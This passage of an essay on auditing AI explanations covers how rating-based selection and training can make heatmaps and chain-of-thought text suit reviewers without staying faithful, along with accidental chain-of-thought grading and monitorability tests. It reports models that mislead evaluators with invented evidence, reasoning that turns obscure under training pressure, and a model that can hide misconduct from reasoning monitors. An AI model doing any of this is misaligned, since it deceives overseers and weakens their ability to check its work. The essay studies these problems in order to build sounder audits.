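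All three explanations reproduced at least 97% of the classifier's outputs on new cases. They could do so without mentioning race or gender because other facts about a defendant correlate with both. An auditor who checked only whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs on ordinary cases would have passed all three.

With about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 9% and 88%. The participants were students rather than judges, and they saw one explanation and could not test it. Lakkaraju and Bastani let another six students query the classifier, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to show how much querying helps.

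Explanations can come to suit reviewers in three ways. A company can choose among explanation methods, settings or prompts by how well reviewers like the results. It can train a model on ratings of its explanations. Or it can deliberately show an auditor whatever is likely to pass.

### Choosing the explanations that reviewers like

A developer can choose an explanation that satisfies reviewers without any training or intent to mislead, because several respectable methods are usually available. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four of them to a single prediction about one person's income, which the model based on 12 facts about the person. One version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the first fact, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, attributed most of it to the ninth. LIME and another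 version of SHAP produced still other rankings.

Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no mathematically unique way to divide a complex model's output among its inputs. Each method makes its own reasonable assumptions, so an engineer who tries several and keeps the one dermatologists prefer has done nothing obviously wrong. But if five methods hide the ruler in 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the ten ruler cases, their approval rates run from 90% to 98%, and the engineer keeps the method with the highest rate, which hides the ruler in eight cases.

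The positive correlation that Yeo and colleagues found between plausibility and faithfulness offers little protection here, because it came from comparing different models.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) measured the effect of such choices on language models. They gave a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice algebra problems and asked it to reason before answering. The prompt included a "math book" containing the solution and an instruction not to use it. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and a reward model, a second network that scores text as a stand-in for a human judge, picked the best one.

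This selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The share fell because the reward model scored correct responses lower when they acknowledged using the solution, much as the dermatologists reject the heatmaps that highlight the ruler.

To check whether higher accuracy meant that the model relied more on the forbidden solution, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the solution in the prompt with one to an unrelated problem. The advantage from having the right solution shrank slightly under selection, from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points, so much of the accuracy gain came from picking better answers in general.

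A second task gives clearer evidence. The model was told to avoid stereotypes and had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession. Selecting the responses that scored best raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. Naming the profession instead of using a neutral word such as "person" added 7.6 points to that share before selection and 20.9 points after. Admissions of bias rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

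### Training on ratings

Training has a stronger effect than choosing because it changes what the model produces from then on. Engineers may do it for good reasons. Feedzai retrained JOEL on the concepts that fraud analysts selected. An explanation penalty trains a network on where its heatmap falls. On VGG-16, this penalty improved the heatmaps far more than the diagnoses.

Ferreira and colleagues also trained their model on the reward model's preferences. The model wrote ten responses to each question, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The researchers counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer matched the cue and changed when they removed the cue, but the explanation did not mention it. They tried reward models of two sizes. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations, first for the model's most likely response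 and then, after the slash, for the majority answer among 16 responses.

| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% / 27.2% | 13.7% / 14.1% |
| Scores from the larger reward model | 27.2% / 33.9% | 20.8% / 25.0% |
| Scores from the smaller reward model | 25.7% / 34.0% | 13.2% / 9.8% |

Training on the larger reward model's scores made explanations less faithful in every comparison, and on pronouns it nearly doubled the majority-answer figure. The smaller reward model had the opposite effect on pronouns. Whether training on ratings makes explanations less faithful therefore depends on what the judge rates highly, and a hospital can't assume that its reviewers will resemble either reward model.

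The judges in that study were software. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate human ratings, then trains a language model to score well on it. The study used two models of about 7 billion parameters, which were small even then and are now several generations old.

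One model answered questions about stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Its rewards came from either a reward model built for this task or a general one that reflects chatbot users' preferences. The other model wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests. This test-based reward imitated the study's human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

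For the main experiment, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Rise in wrong outputs accepted |
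|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 18.3 points |

After training, the outputs were barely more correct. The question-answering model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. A detection method that had found deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on these outputs, which is another reason not to judge a test by planted flaws alone.

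The study is evidence about approval and correctness, and only indirectly about faithfulness, because arguing for an answer is different from describing how the model reached it. A later re-examination has also weakened that evidence considerably.

### The dispute over the human-ratings study

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original study's code cut the stories to a small fraction of their length before passing them to the language model. According to GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it had no way to check whether an answer was correct and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

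The trained models had adapted to this. In the re-run, they chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and then argued for it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with the full stories, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so much of the gain came from access to the full stories.

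They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model. The original study's first author told them that the human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help and that the published paper does not mention the restriction.

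The correction makes the study poor evidence that ordinary training on human ratings teaches models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and say that training on user feedback has already caused the problem in commercial products.

A dermatologist who reviews a classifier's heatmap is in much the same position as a reward model that judges answers about a story it has not seen. The dermatologist can check the diagnosis against the photograph but cannot see what the classifier computed, so a rating of the heatmap rewards whatever looks right. Giving the reward model the full story largely solved the problem for answers about stories. Reviewers of explanations have no such text to consult and can check an explanation only by testing the model.

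### Reasoning that OpenAI scored by accident

Companies that want to keep reasoning text informative can still train on it by mistake. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let chains of thought influence rewards while training several GPT-5 models. The graders, also language models, should have scored only the answers and actions, but some could also read the reasoning.

SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos* lists the affected training. In the table, "prompt injection" means an instruction hidden in material the model reads.

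| What the grader scored | Models affected | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the work | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Under 0.6% |
| Usefulness of the work | GPT-5.4 mini | Under 1.5% |
| Needless requests for confirmation | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | – |
| Falling for prompt injections | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | Under 0.3% |

GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found the errors with a new automatic system that scans the material sent to graders for reasoning text. The company corrected the affected rewards and reported no significant loss in how well the models' reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

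OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review describes two main pieces of evidence. Graders that could read the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that could not, and OpenAI's measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error, and the measure did not change. The company did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

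Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for either measurement to detect.

In the review's hypothetical example, a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The review puts the affected share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5%, the figure SDP Noticias gives for GPT-5.4 mini. The penalty would then apply to 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 samples in a million, though the review gives ten times that number, apparently by mistake. The model might learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning without changing anything OpenAI measures.

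Whether so few samples could have this effect depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately scored reasoning, and all but one had more affected samples than any released model. The properties it examined did not change. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but points out that rare admissions might respond differently. It tentatively estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed signs of dangerous goals or something similar.

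The review also depends on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI added important information after Redwood Research asked for it, but some of its claims still rest on evidence it has not shared. The reviewer says the analysis would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward while training Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

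In experiments, stronger pressure has made reasoning text less informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports this effect from direct pressure on the reasoning and recommends against such pressure. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) reports a similar loss when a flawed reward applied only to the output. Hiding the reasoning from graders is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. Redwood Research thinks such indirect effects, or training new models on the outputs of old ones, may matter more than the accidental scoring did.

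### Explanations from a company under audit

In the cases described so far, nobody wanted to mislead the auditor, but some companies may. Researchers have repeatedly shown that companies can manipulate the explanations that standard methods produce.

Bordt and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers, argue that the problem is more fundamental than manipulation. They distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. Their cooperative example is a company that builds skin-cancer software with the doctors who use it. In their adversarial example, a bank has to explain to a customer why it refused a loan. The customer may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank would prefer one that gives no grounds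 for doing so.

European law calls for information about automated decisions so that people can trust them, contest them or improve their chances next time. Bordt and colleagues point out that an explanation serves these purposes only if it is true. But a complex model's decision has no single true explanation, even for an expert who can inspect everything. A bank, for example, can choose the explanation method, its settings and sometimes the reference data, and can defend each choice. It can therefore give the customer a convenient explanation that no one could prove false.

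They think testing the explanation does not help much. An outside examiner with little access can check only whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, while one with enough access to test the explanation thoroughly could test the decisions directly instead. They conclude that explanations computed after the fact are unsuitable for adversarial settings, and that if society is unwilling to leave the bank any discretion, it should require a model that people can understand without such explanations.

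This conclusion seems too strong for an expert audit. Even with full access, an auditor cannot test every feature of a photograph, and explanations can suggest where to start. In DeGrave's audit, pairs of images drew the dermatologists' attention to pink skin, which led them to find that the classifiers responded to it. Some explanations are also better than others, even if there is no single true one. If a ruler changes the diagnosis, a heatmap that never highlights rulers is misleading by any reasonable standard.

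The argument is more persuasive about who should control the explanations. A manufacturer that picks the heatmap method can pick one that gives the auditor nothing worth testing and no reason to look further. An audit is therefore safer if the auditor can run other methods on the same cases.

Bordt and colleagues note that someone who supplies explanations over a long period has a reason to be truthful, because a false one would make people trust them less later. This gives recurring audits an advantage over the customer's single request, but only if somebody can find out that an explanation was false. Auditors who only count approvals would never find this out, even with four audits a year.

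The hospital's case is not fully cooperative either. The manufacturer and the dermatologists both want a classifier that works, but the hospital would create a conflict of interest if its contract allowed renewal only when experts approve at least 95% of heatmaps. The manufacturer would then have a reason to prefer the lesion-only method, because the faithful method, with the 90% approval rate given at the start of this section, would lose it the contract.

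### When optimising an explanation is harmless

Trying to improve an explanation's score does not always make it less faithful. Yan and Hewitt cite *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann et al., 2026) for the finding that reasoning text can become obscure when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. The three terms in that title also fit the hospital's heatmaps.

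A score is orthogonal to faithfulness if faithful and misleading explanations can earn it equally easily. One example is a bonus for using colours that colour-blind doctors can distinguish. Both heatmap methods can earn it in all 100 cases, so it doesn't favour the lesion-only one. A limit on length may not be orthogonal to faithfulness. If a fraud alert has room for only one factor and the model relied on two, the explanation has to omit one of them, and ratings will influence which one it omits.

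Reviewer approval conflicts with faithfulness in exactly the 10 cases where the classifier relied on the ruler. Repairing the classifier removes the conflict, because a faithful heatmap then highlights the lesion, which is what reviewers approve. This is a good reason to use reviewers' rejections to correct the model before using them to choose or train an explanation method.

An input test is aligned with faithfulness, because explanations that describe the model correctly are more likely to pass. Suppose the engineers score each method by

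score = heatmaps accepted + *w* × heatmaps that pass the test

where *w* is the weight of the test. If the test is perfect, the faithful method scores 90 + 100*w* and the lesion-only method 100 + 90*w*. The faithful method wins only if *w* is greater than 1, so a test that counts for less than the experts' approval does not change the choice. If the test catches only a share *t* of the misleading heatmaps, the lesion-only method scores 100 + (100 − 10*t*)*w*, and *w* has to be greater than 1/*t*. A test that misses half of them must count more than twice as much as approval.

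Ferreira and colleagues tried a version of this. Before the reward model scored a response, the software checked whether the answer changed when the cue was absent. In the more selective version, it checked whether the answer matched the cue only when the cue was present. It then added a sentence to those responses saying that the model had used the cue, so the reward model could take this into account.

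With the larger reward model, this reduced the share of unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task from 20.8% to 12.3%, slightly below the 13.7% before any training. On algebra, the share fell from 27.2% to 23.6%. These figures are for the single most likely response. For majority answers on algebra, the share was still 32.5%, above the 27.2% before training. Across both versions of the check, both tasks and both reward models, the result was better than training on the ordinary score in 14 of 16 comparisons.

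The researchers knew in advance which cue to remove, and they could remove it cleanly. An engineer can do the same for rulers once an audit has found them. But nobody can add a test to the score for a feature that nobody suspects, and training on approval still favours explanations that leave it out.

Plausibility may also be a worthwhile goal in its own right. A patient who receives a diagnosis needs an explanation they can understand, and a faithful account of a network's activations would be useless to them. On this view, an explanation for users is part of the product, and a company may use user ratings to improve it like any other part. Bordt and colleagues accept something similar for cooperative settings, where they expect the company to look for the explanation that most helps its users. Chen and Talwalkar describe highlights that improved people's decisions even though they contained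 no information about the model.

This is reasonable when readers use the text to understand their own situation or to do a task. It is less reasonable when they use it to decide how far to trust the model, as the law students did. Separate texts could serve both needs. OpenAI suggests that a second model could summarize the chain of thought for users, while the company leaves the original reasoning unrestricted for monitoring. The hospital could likewise use patients' ratings to adjust the wording of their letters, but not the heatmaps that its dermatologists audit. The letters would still have to be honest about the diagnosis. If a letter attributes the result to the shape of the mole when the model relied on the ruler, the patient may agree to a biopsy for a false reason.

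## Keeping expert review informative once its results are used

When the hospital's dermatologists report that the model relies on a shortcut, such as the rulers in some photographs, the engineers need those photographs, the heatmaps and the doctors' reasons to find the cause. But they can also use these details to make the heatmaps look acceptable without fixing the model, for example by switching to a heatmap method that leaves rulers out. Every detail that helps with the repair therefore makes the same review a weaker test next quarter. If the dermatologists shared only an approval rate, the test would stay strong, but the engineers would not know what to fix.

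The hospital cannot remove this conflict, but it can decide which details the engineers get and what evidence they must show before anyone accepts a repair.

### Separate scores and confirmed repairs

An audit report should give approval and faithfulness as separate figures. The dermatologists judge whether the highlighted feature is a good medical reason, and the engineers run an input test on the same cases to see whether the classifier used it. An average would hide a gap between the two figures. A method with 98% approval and a 60% pass rate on input tests has the same average, 79%, as one with 80% and 78%.

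*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that supports this separation. Experts in the study trusted explanations that matched what they already knew, whereas laypeople's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model. The finding about experts fits the law students' answers about bail. The finding about laypeople is more surprising, since people reading an explanation cannot see what the model computed.

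Producing separate scores takes engineering time. Software can paste a ruler into 300 photographs, but realistically changing a mole's pigment pattern may require a generative model, as it did in DeGrave's audit.

The hospital should also accept a repair only when an input test confirms that it worked. The evidence for this rule is good, because Pahde and colleagues' penalty on VGG-16 cleaned up the heatmaps but did not correct most of the misdiagnoses.

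A test that decides whether a repair is accepted soon becomes a target too. If the engineers know which ruler the hospital pastes in, they can train on that ruler. Only some of the scale bars that Winkler and colleagues tested caused many false alarms, so a classifier that ignores one bar may still react to another. The final test should use rulers the engineers did not have during the repair, which means someone has to keep collecting new ones.

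### Fresh and withheld cases

Re-testing the cases that led to a finding exaggerates the improvement, even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose 40 explanations are borderline, and a dermatologist rejects each of them half the time. The first review rejects about 20. If the dermatologist sees those 20 again, unchanged, about 10 will now pass, and the engineers will seem to have repaired half of them.

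Choosing among versions has a similar effect. Suppose the engineers try 20 versions of a heatmap method on 50 known cases, and every version has a true pass rate of 74%. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will pass about 85% of the cases by luck. On fresh cases, it will pass about 74%.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers met this problem in their own tests. They had sampled a model's answers to each question 30 times with a cue and 30 times without it, then kept the questions on which the cue seemed to have an effect. On many of those questions, the apparent effect was due to chance. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to select questions and the rest to compute the score. In one test, the old method had made a model's reasoning appear to become less revealing late in training.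 This decline turned out to be an artefact, and the new method left too few questions for a reliable score.

Fresh cases also guard against memorised answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects the model's exposure to old flaws inflated this score. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. For the hospital, fresh cases would be photographs taken after the last retraining.

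Withholding works on the same principle, but with cases the auditor already has. The auditor might give the engineers eight of twelve ruler cases and keep four. If the repair works in only half of such cases, the chance that all four pass is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Withholding leaves the engineers with fewer examples, and the auditor needs new ones once the four have been used to decide on a release. If rulers cause trouble in 2% of photographs, finding four more cases means checking about 200 photographs at random.

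Withheld information can leak through the names of files and variables. OpenAI retired a test in which a model had to pick protein binders from five candidates without being told how many were real. Some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a variable whose name contained "single_true". A folder called "ruler_test" could reveal as much to the hospital's engineers.

The auditor can also withhold some criteria, such as the fact that the next review will count hair as well as rulers. The argument for this is the same as for keeping exam questions secret, and it rests on reasoning rather than on a trial with audits of explanations. If the dermatologists find a fault that could harm patients, the auditor is ethically obliged to tell the engineers about it, but can still withhold individual cases.

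### Rotating the reviewers

Engineers who work with the same two dermatologists for years learn their tastes. If one dermatologist dislikes heatmaps that spill over the edge of a mole, the engineers may trim them, which may also remove a faint patch on a ruler that could have shown the model was relying on it. A new reviewer without that dislike might ask why the heatmaps are so tidy.

This safeguard is also based on reasoning and has not been tested here. It does not help against expectations that the whole profession shares. Most dermatologists would prefer a heatmap that shows only the lesion, so replacing one dermatologist with another would not remove that preference from the reviews.

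Rotation also makes quarterly results harder to compare, because a stricter newcomer lowers the approval rate even if nothing else has changed. The hospital could replace one reviewer at a time and have the outgoing and incoming dermatologists grade the same 50 cases independently. That takes extra hours, and the hospital still loses some of the outgoing reviewer's knowledge of how the classifier tends to fail.

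### Keeping ratings out of the training reward

Engineers can use reviewers' ratings to decide what to investigate without also using them to reward a model for its explanations. The evidence for keeping ratings out of the reward comes mainly from language models and is mixed, since the two reward models that Ferreira and colleagues tried sometimes had opposite effects.

Direct pressure on reasoning text can do more damage. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. A second model that read the reasoning became much worse at telling what the first had done. The reasoning first became much shorter, and later in training some of it was just single filler words such as "Weasel". Ordinary ratings would not reward obscurity so openly, so this is evidence that training can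 have this effect, but not that reviewers' ratings usually do.

OpenAI's policy is to avoid strong training pressure directly on chains of thought, although it has broken this policy by accident. Following it means engineers give up an easy way to make explanations clearer. An explanation penalty is a borderline case because it uses the experts' marks to train the diagnostic model, so engineers then need an input test to check whether the repair worked. The policy also doesn't stop managers from choosing between versions by approval rate.

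### Four quarterly audits

In an invented example, a hospital reviews 300 fresh explanations each quarter. Dermatologists approve or reject each one, and engineers run an input test on it.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by experts | 78% | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| Passed the input test | 74% | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Approved but failed, at least | 12 | 33 | 60 | 69 |

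The last row follows from the other two. In the fourth quarter the dermatologists rejected only 9 explanations, but 78 failed the test. Even if all 9 were among the failures, the dermatologists had approved the other 69.

The margin of error for each pass rate is

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 300) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 points. For the difference between two quarters it is about 7 points, so the small movements in the pass rate mean nothing. The 19-point rise in approval is far too large to be chance.

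This pattern suggests that the explanations have come to suit the reviewers better without describing the classifier more accurately. The hospital should rule out four other causes before accepting that conclusion.

The engineers may have repaired the classifier. A heatmap that highlights a ruler passes the input test if the classifier used the ruler, so removing that shortcut can raise approval without changing the pass rate. The engineers can check for a repair by adding rulers to new photographs of harmless moles. If the ruler changed the diagnosis in 30% of such photographs in the first quarter and changes it in 5% now, much of the rise in approval reflects a repair, but not if the figure is still 30%.

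The dermatologists may have become more lenient. Showing them explanations from the first quarter again, without marking them as repeats, would reveal this. If they approved 39 of 50 the first time and now approve 48, their standard has slipped, whereas if they approve 39 again, it has probably held.

The cases may have become easier, perhaps because staff now take fewer photographs with rulers. Comparing the mix of cameras, diagnoses and rulers in each sample would show whether this happened.

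Finally, the pass rate on the input test may already be about as high as it can go. If clumsy editing makes a quarter of the faithful explanations fail, the pass rate cannot rise much above 75%, however good the heatmaps become. The engineers can check for this by running the test on a classifier with a planted fault, where they know which explanations are correct.

A real improvement in the explanations would raise the pass rate by more than the margin, say from 74% to 85%. Approval might fall at first, perhaps from 78% to 70%, because more faithful heatmaps would show more cases where the classifier relies on a ruler. After the engineers repaired the classifier, approval might rise to 90%, and adding a ruler would change far fewer diagnoses. A manager who judged the engineers by approval alone would count the improved explanations as a failure.

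### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI has a measure of this kind for reasoning text and repeats it across models. Its 2025 paper, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, introduced 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In each evaluation, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, tries to predict something about the first model's behavior. Monitorability is how well the monitor succeeds, and no expert has to rate how convincing the reasoning sounds.

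A model's written reasoning can be monitorable without being fully faithful. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing long multiplication does not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can supply that fact can still follow it.

The evaluations establish what the model did in three ways:

- Intervention tests add a cue, such as a patient's own guess at the diagnosis, and ask the monitor whether it influenced the answer.
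- Process tests use mathematics and physics problems that, according to experts, have only a few possible solutions. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should find one of those solutions in its reasoning.
- Outcome tests use tasks where misconduct leaves proof. If a program passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated.

The basic score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

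which is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts used. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25. Unlike some common measures, the score does not change merely because one model cheats more often than another.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint added 60 percentage points, so it caused at least 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers therefore gets the maximum detection score. This threshold is lenient because the true share can be higher. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers, and the monitor could miss almost a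 quarter of those and still get the maximum score.

In the first results, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Two large training runs showed no lasting decline in monitorability on average, although the score for GPT-5.1 Codex Max dropped considerably for a time in the middle. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped, mostly because of its new reasoning and less because of its reply. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's other models.

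Guan and colleagues trained a model to avoid mentioning three topics in its reasoning, including cheating on its reward. Only one of the 13 evaluations showed a small drop. An auditor who had run only the other twelve would have missed it, so an audit needs a wide range of tests as well as secret ones.

In April 2026, OpenAI published most of the datasets and the scoring code, and added scores for several older models to their system cards. It left out evaluations that use private or restricted data. Other companies can now run the same tests, but anyone can also train on them. The unpublished evaluations could serve as withheld cases, although outsiders cannot check their results.

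### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor at most lengths than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw everything the model wrote and did also performed worse, while those that saw only its actions and final answers performed better.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, some of it empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length. The gap remained in two tests, including the one with the patient's guess. In that test, the guess shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like independent medical grounds, so a doctor reviewing it would probably approve it.

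On the same test, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's guess more often than Sol's had, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement. An auditor needs both the reasoning and the final answer, since a model may mention in its answer what its reasoning leaves out.

OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, can often hide misconduct from monitors that read only its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading chains of thought.

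The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI staff attribute it to the model's greater ability, which lets it do more without writing anything down, rather than to training pressure on its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* also attributes much of the decline to ability but argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend. It suggests other possible contributors, including a small change to the model's architecture and the fact that training data now describes how companies monitor reasoning. If OpenAI staff are right, keeping ratings out of the reward will not be enough to keep reasoning informative.

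OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in the score beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. This commitment gives the company a reason to raise the score, so the tests will need fresh and withheld cases as much as the hospital's audit does.

### Training on interpretability signals

Interpretability methods examine a network's internals and can find signals such as the ruler direction in the skin classifier. Auditors can check explanations against what these methods find, but researchers disagree about whether engineers should also train on these signals.

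Goodfire, one of the outside assessors at OpenAI, argues in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that developers should see what each training example teaches before a model learns it, instead of training the model, testing it and then guessing what to change. For example, training on many texts that do arithmetic in the voice of a pirate makes a model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits the gradient, which determines how an example changes the model, into labelled components, so that engineers can keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate voice. It concedes that simply deleting the pirate component fails, because the model learns the voice another way, but says that other algorithms avoid this.

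Its main evidence concerns hallucinations, false statements that a language model makes up. Goodfire used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to reward a model for avoiding them. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, so the model could not earn a reward only by changing its activations. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. These results are the company's account of its own method, and they cover one kind of fault. A model could still learn to write false statements that the probe misses.

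*Goodfire and training on interpretability* states the usual objection that if engineers penalise whatever a detector finds, the model learns to do the same thing where the detector misses it, and the detector gradually stops working. The post leaves open whether splitting the gradient avoids this problem. Splitting can work only if the labels cover everything important that an example teaches.

Pahde and colleagues' correction of a vision transformer gives the objection some support. After they penalised one internal direction, the signal along that direction no longer showed whether the correction had worked.

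*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this research without endorsing the use of internals to train the most advanced models. Its author does not know whether that use would do more good than harm, and thinks it is a mistake not to find out. This position is sensible for small experimental models, where a failure has minor consequences.

Engineers can also use the same tools to diagnose problems without using their output as a training reward. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* suggests that such tools might have helped OpenAI trace its testers' vague unease about the GPT-4o update to a cause before the release. When an engineer changes the training data in response to a tool's output, this still puts some optimization pressure on that output, but far less than a training process that uses it millions of times.

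Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The newsletter thezvi compares Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

Goodfire acknowledges that training on a signal may spoil it as an independent check, and proposes training with one set of methods and testing with another. This works only if the two sets fail in different ways. Suppose the hospital's engineers train against the ruler direction in one layer and then test with a direction from the next layer. Both directions come from the same photographs and the same kind of linear classifier, so both may miss the same part of the ruler signal. The engineers can test without relying on either direction by adding real rulers to new photographs and checking whether the diagnosis still changes.
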